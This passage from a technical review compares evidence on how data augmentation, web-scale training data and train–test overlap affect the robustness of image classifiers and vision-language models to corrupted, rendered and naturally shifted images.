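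Every network's error on storefront images roughly doubled when the images came from France. AugMix lowered the error on these images by 1.3 points compared with the standard network, while the other methods raised it. Using images from an older camera or an earlier year made little difference even to the standard network, whose error stayed below 29%, so augmentation could do little to reduce the error from those shifts.

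On images of clothing, augmentation raised the score about as much under the usual conditions as under shifted ones, so it improved recognition without making the network more robust. Even random erasing, which imitates occlusion, raised the score on heavily occluded garments only from 41.2 to 42.6, while style transfer raised it to 43.2.

### Where the two studies agree

Hendrycks and colleagues presented their results as evidence against an earlier version of Taori and colleagues' study, which did not include ImageNet-R or DeepAugment. The final version includes both, and its measurements agree with those of Hendrycks and colleagues. On ImageNet-R, the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points with ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 with ResNet-50. Only some models trained on more data and a few adversarially trained models did better. The same combination gave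 no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

Both groups also found that augmentation hardly helps on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. DeepAugment with AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy there from 2.2% to 3.9%.

Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-C a systematic proxy for real-world robustness, while Taori and colleagues consider its average score a poor predictor. How well it predicts robustness depends on the shift and on which models are compared. Over all non-standard models, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R is only 0.35. When Taori and colleagues left out the adversarially trained models and those with more training data, it rose to 0.76. For choosing between augmentation methods, ImageNet-C is therefore a fairly good guide to results on ImageNet-R, but it gives almost no indication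 of which method will do best on ObjectNet.

### Texture and local image statistics

Hendrycks and colleagues explain the pattern by what each shift changes. Their augmentations alter texture and other local image statistics, meaning the way neighbouring pixels vary together, so training on them should help when a natural shift changes the same properties, as embroidery, pencil strokes and blur do. A photo of a French bakery has the usual photographic texture but shows a different façade, and none of the augmentations changes the design of a building. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow that a more varied augmentation might cover such changes.

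Results on video frames fit this explanation. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on individual corruptions and tested them on YTBB-Robust. Training on JPEG compression gave an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 for Gaussian noise. Video frames often contain compression artefacts and slight blur, so a change in local statistics may be part of this shift. But Taori and colleagues do not settle on a cause, and YTBB-Robust is a small set on which even standard models deviate more from the line than elsewhere.

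There is some evidence that adversarial training also helps on ImageNet-R. Some models trained on more data had the highest effective robustness, up to 29.1 points. Among models without extra data, the highest value was 22.7 points, from an adversarially trained network with extra layers that remove noise from its internal signals. This network was also 5.7 points more accurate on renditions than its standard counterpart. Adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail, which changes most when someone redraws a photograph. But it can also reduce accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested misclassified 68.6% of renditions, more than the standard network.

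This explanation is tentative because Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure how much each shift changes local statistics. They inferred it from a description of the datasets after seeing where augmentation helped. Renditions also change outlines and backgrounds, so texture may not be the only thing that matters for them. Two datasets from other groups provide a more independent check.

### Photographs taken by blind people

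Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, assembled 8,900 phone pictures that blind people had taken and sent to sighted helpers to find out what was in them. The pictures show objects from 200 ImageNet categories. Annotators had recorded flaws in most of them, such as blur or poor framing. Because the pictures come from actual use, both the flaws and their frequency are realistic.

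If the texture explanation is right, augmentation should help with the blurred pictures but not with most of the others. The most common flaw was poor framing, in 3,755 pictures, followed by blur in 2,528 and rotation in 1,112. Accuracy was also lowest on pictures with flaws that don't change texture. Compared with pictures without flaws, it was about 6 points lower on blurred pictures, 15 points lower on rotated ones and 18 points lower on those where something covered the object, although only 169 pictures had this flaw.

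Even on the pictures without flaws, accuracy was 31.6 points lower than on ImageNet, compared with 41.9 points lower on the flawed ones. About three quarters of the drop on the flawed pictures therefore has nothing to do with the recorded flaws. It presumably comes from differences in the objects, the rooms and the way people hold things up to a camera when they cannot see its view.

Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 models: 30 standard ones, 60 that used methods such as augmentation or adversarial training, and 10 trained on more data. The table gives the average effective robustness of each group in percentage points. Each row lists the test set that provides the expected accuracy, followed by the one used to measure robustness.

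| Test sets | Standard models | Robustness methods | More training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then all the photographs | −1.3 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet-C, then the flawed photographs | 0.1 | −0.2 | 4.6 |
| Unflawed photographs, then flawed ones | −0.3 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

Their conclusion that the robustness methods provide no robustness on these photographs is slightly too harsh. The average over all 100 models in the first row is close to zero, which suggests that they fitted the line to every model, whereas Taori and colleagues fitted theirs only to standard models. Compared with the standard models, the robustness methods gained about 1.4 points and additional data about 5. The group of 60 also mixes augmentation with other methods, so some of them could have gained more than the average.

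For blur, the results agree well with those on the photographs from Flickr. Across the models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet-C's blurred images went with an extra 0.42 points on blurred pictures taken by blind people. DeepAugment with AugMix improved accuracy by 20 points on synthetic blur and 7 points on Real Blurry Images, a ratio of 0.35.

Improvements on ImageNet-C seem to bring smaller improvements on real flaws, whether they come from augmentation or from a better network. This explanation is simpler than Bafghi and Gurari's suspicion that robustness methods are over-optimised for synthetic corruptions. If they were right, models that used these methods should do clearly worse on real flaws than standard models with the same ImageNet-C accuracy, but the second row of the table shows a difference of only 0.3 points.

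### Real noise in driving videos

The second check concerns noise and a different task. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, tested models of optical flow, which estimate how far each point in a video moves from one frame to the next. They applied 20 corruptions to an animated dataset and measured how much a model's estimates changed:

$$R=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\big\|f_i(I)-f_i(I^c)\big\|$$

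Here, I is the clean input, Iᶜ is the corrupted input, and f_i is the estimated motion at pixel i. The sum runs over the set Ω of all pixels, so R is the average change in the estimated motion. A low R means the model is stable.

To test whether scores on synthetic noise carry over to real noise, Oei and colleagues selected the noisiest 10% of frames from KITTI, a collection of real driving videos. Because these frames have no clean versions, they compared each model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the remaining frames, adjusting for its performance on clean data. Models that were relatively stable under synthetic noise were also relatively robust to the real noise. The one exception was FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected, possibly because its training data included KITTI.

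This supports the idea that synthetic corruptions can stand in for natural shifts in low-level appearance. The support for augmentation is limited, because the nine models differed in architecture and the experiment did not test whether training on noise would have helped. Noisy frames may also differ from the rest in brightness or other ways.

### Augmentation for a known shift

General-purpose augmentation seems to fail on new places because it doesn't change the things that differ between places. Sometimes researchers know what those things are. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied data from several sources, such as cameras or hospitals, where the model must later work on sources it has never seen. They divide the properties of a picture into four groups:

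- properties of the object itself, which help to identify it everywhere
- random variation that has nothing to do with the source or the label, such as whether an animal faces left or right
- properties that differ between sources and are useful everywhere, such as the habitat around a camera
- properties that differ between sources and are useless elsewhere, such as the exact arrangement of trees in front of one camera

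Flipping or cropping an image mostly changes features that are unrelated to the label and don't vary between data sources. Other methods try to remove every difference between sources, including differences that help predict the label. A targeted augmentation preserves those useful differences and randomises only the source-dependent features that are unrelated to the label.

Gao and colleagues designed an augmentation for each of three datasets. In the wildlife dataset, the task is to identify the species in a photo, and the training photos come from 243 fixed cameras. Their method cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from another camera that has photographed the same species. This varies the background but would not put an elephant in a Guatemalan forest.

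The pathology data are small sections of tissue slides, and the model must predict whether each one contains a tumour. Hospitals stain their slides in slightly different colours. The augmentation randomly varies the colours of the two stains but does not change the shapes of the cells, because the shapes carry information about the tumour and the stage of the disease.

For birdsong, the network receives recordings from nine microphones as spectrograms, pictures that show which frequencies sound at each moment. The augmentation pastes a bird's call into another recording from the same region and varies the intensity to imitate different microphone settings. This changes the background noise but keeps regional clues, such as the sounds of insects that live only in the Amazon basin.

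The table shows results on sources that were not in the training data. The wildlife and birdsong scores are macro F1, which accounts for both missed and false identifications and gives every species equal weight. The pathology score is accuracy. All scores are percentages.

| Data | Randomised | Preserved | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | Details of the background | Habitat | 33.3 | 36.5 |
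| Pathology | Stain colour | Shapes of cells, signs of disease stage | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| Birdsong | Background noise, microphone settings | Regional sounds | 31.8 | 37.8 |

The other methods included general augmentations such as MixUp and CutMix, some of which lowered the score. On tissue slides, for example, these two blend the shapes of different cells. The pathology gain is by far the largest, but the shift there is mainly in colour, the kind of low-level property that augmentation handles well. The wildlife result is more informative about new places. General augmentations raised the score on new cameras only about as much as expected from their gains on familiar ones. The targeted method raised it by more than that, so it gave effective robustness.

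*Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) applies the same division to pictures of galaxies, treating the viewing angle as useful information and noise and background as useless.

#### Why more pictures from the same cameras don't help

Gao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, based on linear regression with unlimited data from a limited number of sources. For example, if there are only a few cameras and those in the savanna happen to have a rock in view, the rock predicts savanna animals in the training data. More pictures from the same cameras will not reveal the coincidence, because the rock is in every savanna picture. Only adding cameras or using an augmentation that moves the rock can reveal it.

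Let D be the number of training sources, p the number of properties that differ between sources, and q the number of those that are useful. Let K be the additional error of a model that ignores all p properties, compared with the best possible linear model. The expected additional error on new sources is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no augmentation, or a general one:}\quad & \ge K\Big(1-\frac{D}{p}\Big)\quad\text{if } D<p\\
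\text{all differences randomised:}\quad & = K\\
\text{targeted augmentation:}\quad & \le K\Big(\frac1D+\frac{2(q+2)\ln(4Dq)}{D\,(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here γ² measures how much sources differ from one another relative to the variation within a source, and must be greater than 1. The last bound holds for any r between 0 and 1 that satisfies D > 2(q+2) ln(4Dq)/(1−r)².

Gao and colleagues simulated 5 useful and 500 useless properties, with γ² = 10. With 200 sources, the first formula gives an additional error of at least (1 − 200/505)K, or about 60% of K. For targeted augmentation, r can be 0.23, and the bound is about 6% of K. Removing the useless properties leaves the model with 5 quantities instead of 505 to learn about from the 200 sources.

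According to the second formula, randomising the useful properties as well hurts performance, and the harm doesn't shrink as sources are added. To test this on real data, Gao and colleagues removed the restrictions on pasting. The wildlife score fell from 36.5% to 34.7% when animals could appear on the background from any camera, and the bird-call score fell from 37.8% to 33.7% when calls could appear in recordings from any region, so habitat is worth preserving. But both unrestricted versions still beat training without augmentation, which scored 30.2% and 27.8%. The formulas assume unlimited data, and in simulations with few examples and few sources, randomising everything also beat ordinary training.

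The theory assumes that new cameras come from the same population as the training cameras, so it offers no guarantee for a continent with no training cameras. Targeted augmentation also requires someone to know which differences are irrelevant. The wildlife version needs the outlines of the animals, and the birdsong version needs the position of each call in the recording. Even with targeted augmentation, the birdsong network scored 75.6% on familiar microphones but only 37.8% on new ones.

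The gains were smaller when Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, a large model already trained on captioned pictures from the web. Without augmentation, fine-tuned CLIP scored 43.5% on photos from new wildlife cameras and 96.0% on slides from a new hospital, well above the smaller networks' best results. Targeted augmentation raised these scores to 45.5% and 97.1%.

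## Web-scale training data and overlap with the tests

Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images score well on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R without any special augmentation. Their training data already includes blurry snapshots, heavily compressed files, drawings and paintings, so it can unintentionally cover the kinds of images used in the tests. Experiments show that this overlap explains much of the models' success on renditions, but the evidence is less direct for blur, noise and compression.

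### Instagram pictures and renditions

*The Many Faces of Robustness* contains an early example of this problem. Pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on about a billion Instagram pictures, with hashtags as labels, cut its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, a much larger gain than DeepAugment with AugMix gave. But people post a lot of art on Instagram, and Hendrycks and colleagues had no reason to think that anyone had filtered it out. Without seeing the training pictures, they could not tell whether the renditions in ImageNet-R were still a distribution shift for this model.

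Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million pictures of the usual kind, lowered its error on renditions only from 63.9% to 62.8%. The art in the Instagram data is therefore a likely explanation for the gain from Instagram pretraining, although the Instagram set was also about 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K.

Web-trained models are usually large, and part of their robustness on ImageNet-C may come from their size rather than the content of their training images. Training on ImageNet alone, Hendrycks and colleagues got an mCE of 80.6 with ResNet-50 and 68.5 with a 500-layer ResNet, which is about what AugMix achieved with ResNet-50.

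### Removing test-like pictures from LAION

Researchers can't inspect the Instagram pictures, but they can inspect LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. They can also delete parts of it and train a new model, usually CLIP, on the rest. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text. Training brings the outputs for a picture and its caption closer together and pushes those for mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match.

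A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M gets 62.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, well below the 76% of a standard ResNet-50. But on ImageNet-R it gets 73.5% right, while the ResNet-50 gets 36.1%.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined whether close matches to the test pictures in the training data explain this lead. The paper found that LAION-400M contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the duplicated sketches but only 35% of those least like anything in LAION.

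Their main experiment made LAION as unlike the test pictures as ImageNet is:

1. Remove duplicates within LAION, which leaves about 200 million pictures, and add the ImageNet training set.
2. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, using the features of an existing CLIP model.
3. Delete every LAION picture that is more similar to the test picture than that one.
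4. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

If the ImageNet picture closest to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to it, every LAION picture with a higher similarity to that sketch is removed. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million pictures, and CLIP's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures would get roughly 14% of the sketches right, so CLIP kept about 85% of its lead on ImageNet-Sketch.

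Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out a gap in their procedure. The procedure deletes sketches of dogs that resemble the test sketch but can leave sketches of cats, and a network might learn from those how drawings in general relate to photographs.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore removed renditions of every subject. The team labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether fine texture was present, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers to accept a picture only when confident, so that about 98% of the accepted pictures were classified correctly.

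By this strict count, at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION pictures, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Even when the 2023 experiment deleted pictures for six test sets at once, it removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions, and at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were renditions.

The table shows CLIP's accuracy in percent after training on 57 million pictures of different kinds. The test sets also contain no pictures from the wrong category.

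| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them. The ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training pictures, so more photographs alone did not close the gap. The natural-only set also lacks the many ambiguous pictures in LAION, but adding clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy.

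Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP trained without renditions generalises to them about as poorly as ImageNet-trained models do. Most of the lead that CLIP kept in the 2023 experiment therefore disappeared in the 2024 one, which is the better test of whether a model can handle a style it has not seen. Training on more photographs did help indirectly, because models then needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. On unusual photographs, such as those in ObjectNet, the natural-only models had as much effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION, so the advantage of varied training data on those shifts doesn't depend on renditions.

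### Is ImageNet-C still new to these models?

Neither study removed blurred, noisy or compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, approached corruptions from the other side, by building a test from distortions that should be rare even on the web. They offer three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C no longer serves this purpose:

- Searches of LAION for the names of corruptions and related terms easily turned up pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage.
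- Modern models average close to 60% or more on ImageNet-C even as severity rises, but much less on LAION-C.
- The Fréchet Inception Distance, computed here with CLIP features, is about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

The scores are the weakest evidence because low scores partly result from the benchmark's design. Li and colleagues adjusted LAION-C so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess at the highest level. The search shows that corrupted pictures exist in LAION but not how common they are. The distance is more informative, though it can't show that the corrupted pictures caused the good results.

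ImageNet-C also remains somewhat useful for ranking models. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, its Kendall rank correlation with LAION-C was 0.66, which means that about five in six pairs of models were in the same order on both benchmarks.

LAION-C has 131,040 pictures, made from ImageNet validation images in 16 broad categories. Each distortion has five levels.

| Distortion | What it does | Mildest to strongest level |
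|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 224 to 60 columns of lines |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes in small patches of other pictures | 100 to 1,200 patches |
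| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 brightness levels |

At the strongest level, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object.

### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen students classified 11,400 of these pictures in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. They practised on different distortions so they would not get used to the ones in the test.

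The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. Guessing gives about 6%. Each student saw two distortions, so the "best person" row combines the top scorers on each distortion.

| Model or observer | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, giant | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02, large | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
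| CLIP, large | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 98.6 | 57.8 |
| CLIP, base | 36.8 | 35.8 | 35.2 | 37.6 | 19.2 | 54.0 | 36.4 |
| Vision transformer, base, ImageNet-21K | 46.4 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 42.4 | 17.6 | 71.4 | 47.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 | 50.2 |
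| Best person | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 | 47.0 |

The best models now match or beat the best human observers, whereas in the 2018 experiments people handled nearly every distortion better than standard networks. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, already beat the average person. The models' lead comes from shapes, stickers and the checkerboard. The best person was still ahead on mosaics and nearly tied with the best model on glitched pictures.

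Some of that lead may come from the background. When stickers hide nearly the whole object, a strip of water can still suggest a boat, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use such clues more than people do. The pattern of mistakes also differs. Li and colleagues measured how often a model and the human observers were right or wrong on the same pictures, compared with chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

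Here p_o is the observed share of pictures on which a person and a model were both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If people are right 60% of the time and a model 80%, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. An observed agreement of 70% then gives a κ of 0.32. A κ of 1 would mean they made mistakes on exactly the same pictures, and the measured values were all below 0.5.

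The base-sized CLIP model, pretrained on two billion web images, scored 11 points below a transformer of similar size pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The two models split images into patches of different sizes, so the training data may not be the cause of the gap, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that the scale of the data alone makes a model robust to new distortions.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a huge CLIP-based transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the LAION-C distortions. Its average accuracy on distorted pictures rose from 57% to 88%, with 97% on glitched pictures and 67% on those with stickers. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one percentage point. The experiment was meant only to show that the distorted pictures contain enough information to classify most of them, and the results support this. Li and colleagues ask others not to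 train on LAION-C except for analysis.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found them fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain so many examples, but more sensitive to noise, blur and snow. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 84 CLIP models in which the design of the image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

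In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) ran a much broader test of 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using 49 kinds of distortion, 42 of them at three levels. The table shows the average loss of accuracy for nine of the models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. Removing the picture lowers accuracy by 46.7 percentage points.

| Change to the picture | Loss (percentage points) |
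|---|---|
| Upsampling, strong | about 31 |
| Elastic distortion, strong | about 25 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 |
| Frosted-glass blur, mild | 8.1 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 3.2 |
| Lower brightness, strong | 1.6 |
| Automatic contrast | 0.0 |

Strong JPEG compression also did less harm than mild frosted-glass blur. Most mild distortions lowered scores by a point or less, and larger models were not consistently more robust. Saxena and colleagues did not test the cause of the weakness, but they think it comes from the way vision transformers cut images into patches, because stretching and resampling disturb the patterns inside each patch.

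The training data may also explain why some corruptions are harder than others. Compressed and dark pictures are common on the web, while photographs with frosted-glass blur or elastic distortions are rare. Both of these rare distortions come from ImageNet-C, so parts of that older benchmark are still hard for models that do well on the rest. But mild frosted-glass blur hurt performance more than the stronger levels did, which suggests that its settings also matter.

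The losses from flipping and inversion should be read more cautiously. Flipping a picture can change the right answer to "What is to the left of the car?", and inverting it changes its colours. In those cases, a model that answers correctly about the altered picture is marked wrong.

Severe noise and blur do the most harm when a question depends on small details. In Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, a version of Qwen-2.5-VL scored 81.8% on questions about text in ordinary pictures, 70.9% with severe weather effects, and about 34% with severe noise or blur. Some of this loss is unavoidable because letters erased by blur cannot be read.

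Ideally a model would warn the user when a picture is too poor. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models to predict their accuracy on pictures with blur, noise, compression or hidden parts. Of 25 open models, 23 overestimated the drop in their accuracy under blur. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came much closer, but their predictions were 2 to 3 points less accurate than assuming the average drop of the open models.

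### Augmentation in the training of large models

There is little controlled evidence on how much augmentation adds once a model has trained on web-scale data. Li and colleagues did not train the same model with and without augmentation. Their closest comparison is between two wide ResNets trained only on ImageNet. The 50-layer model, trained with RandAugment, which applies simple operations at random, averaged 24.0% on LAION-C, while the 101-layer model, trained with a plainer recipe, averaged 21.4%. The 50-layer model was 22 points better on the checkerboard but worse on mosaics, lines and glitches. RandAugment normally includes brightness changes, so that gain again seems to come from augmentation that resembles the test.

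Masked pretraining, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, partly resembles augmentations that blank out rectangles. Li and colleagues suggest that masked pretraining explains EVA's good results on shapes and stickers. BEiT v2, which also had masked pretraining, fits this explanation on only one of the two, with 43.8% on stickers and 11.8% on shapes.

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding resampling, elastic distortion, flips and blur to the pretraining of vision-language models, but did not train a model this way. Flips would need particular care because a caption that mentions left or right becomes false when the picture is mirrored.

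Parikh and colleagues did test a related method, which distorts a model's internal description of the picture instead of the pixels. The image network describes each small patch by a list of numbers, z. During fine-tuning, the method replaces about 2% of these lists with a blank marker and adds noise to another 10%:

$$\tilde z=(1-\tau)\,z+\tau\,\epsilon$$

where ε is Gaussian noise and τ is a random strength of at most 0.15. The language model still has to give the right answer, and a small extra network has to recover the undistorted features from one of its middle layers. Users run the finished model without any of these additions.

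On ten question sets, the method raised Qwen-2.5-VL's average score by 1.8 points on clean images and 3.0 on severely corrupted ones. For LLaVA, an older model, the gains were 0.9 and 2.3 points. Part of the benefit is therefore better general performance, and the recovery task may contribute as much as the noise. The method changed little where corruption does the most damage. Severe noise lowered Qwen-2.5-VL's score on questions about text by 47.7 points without the method and 47.2 with it.
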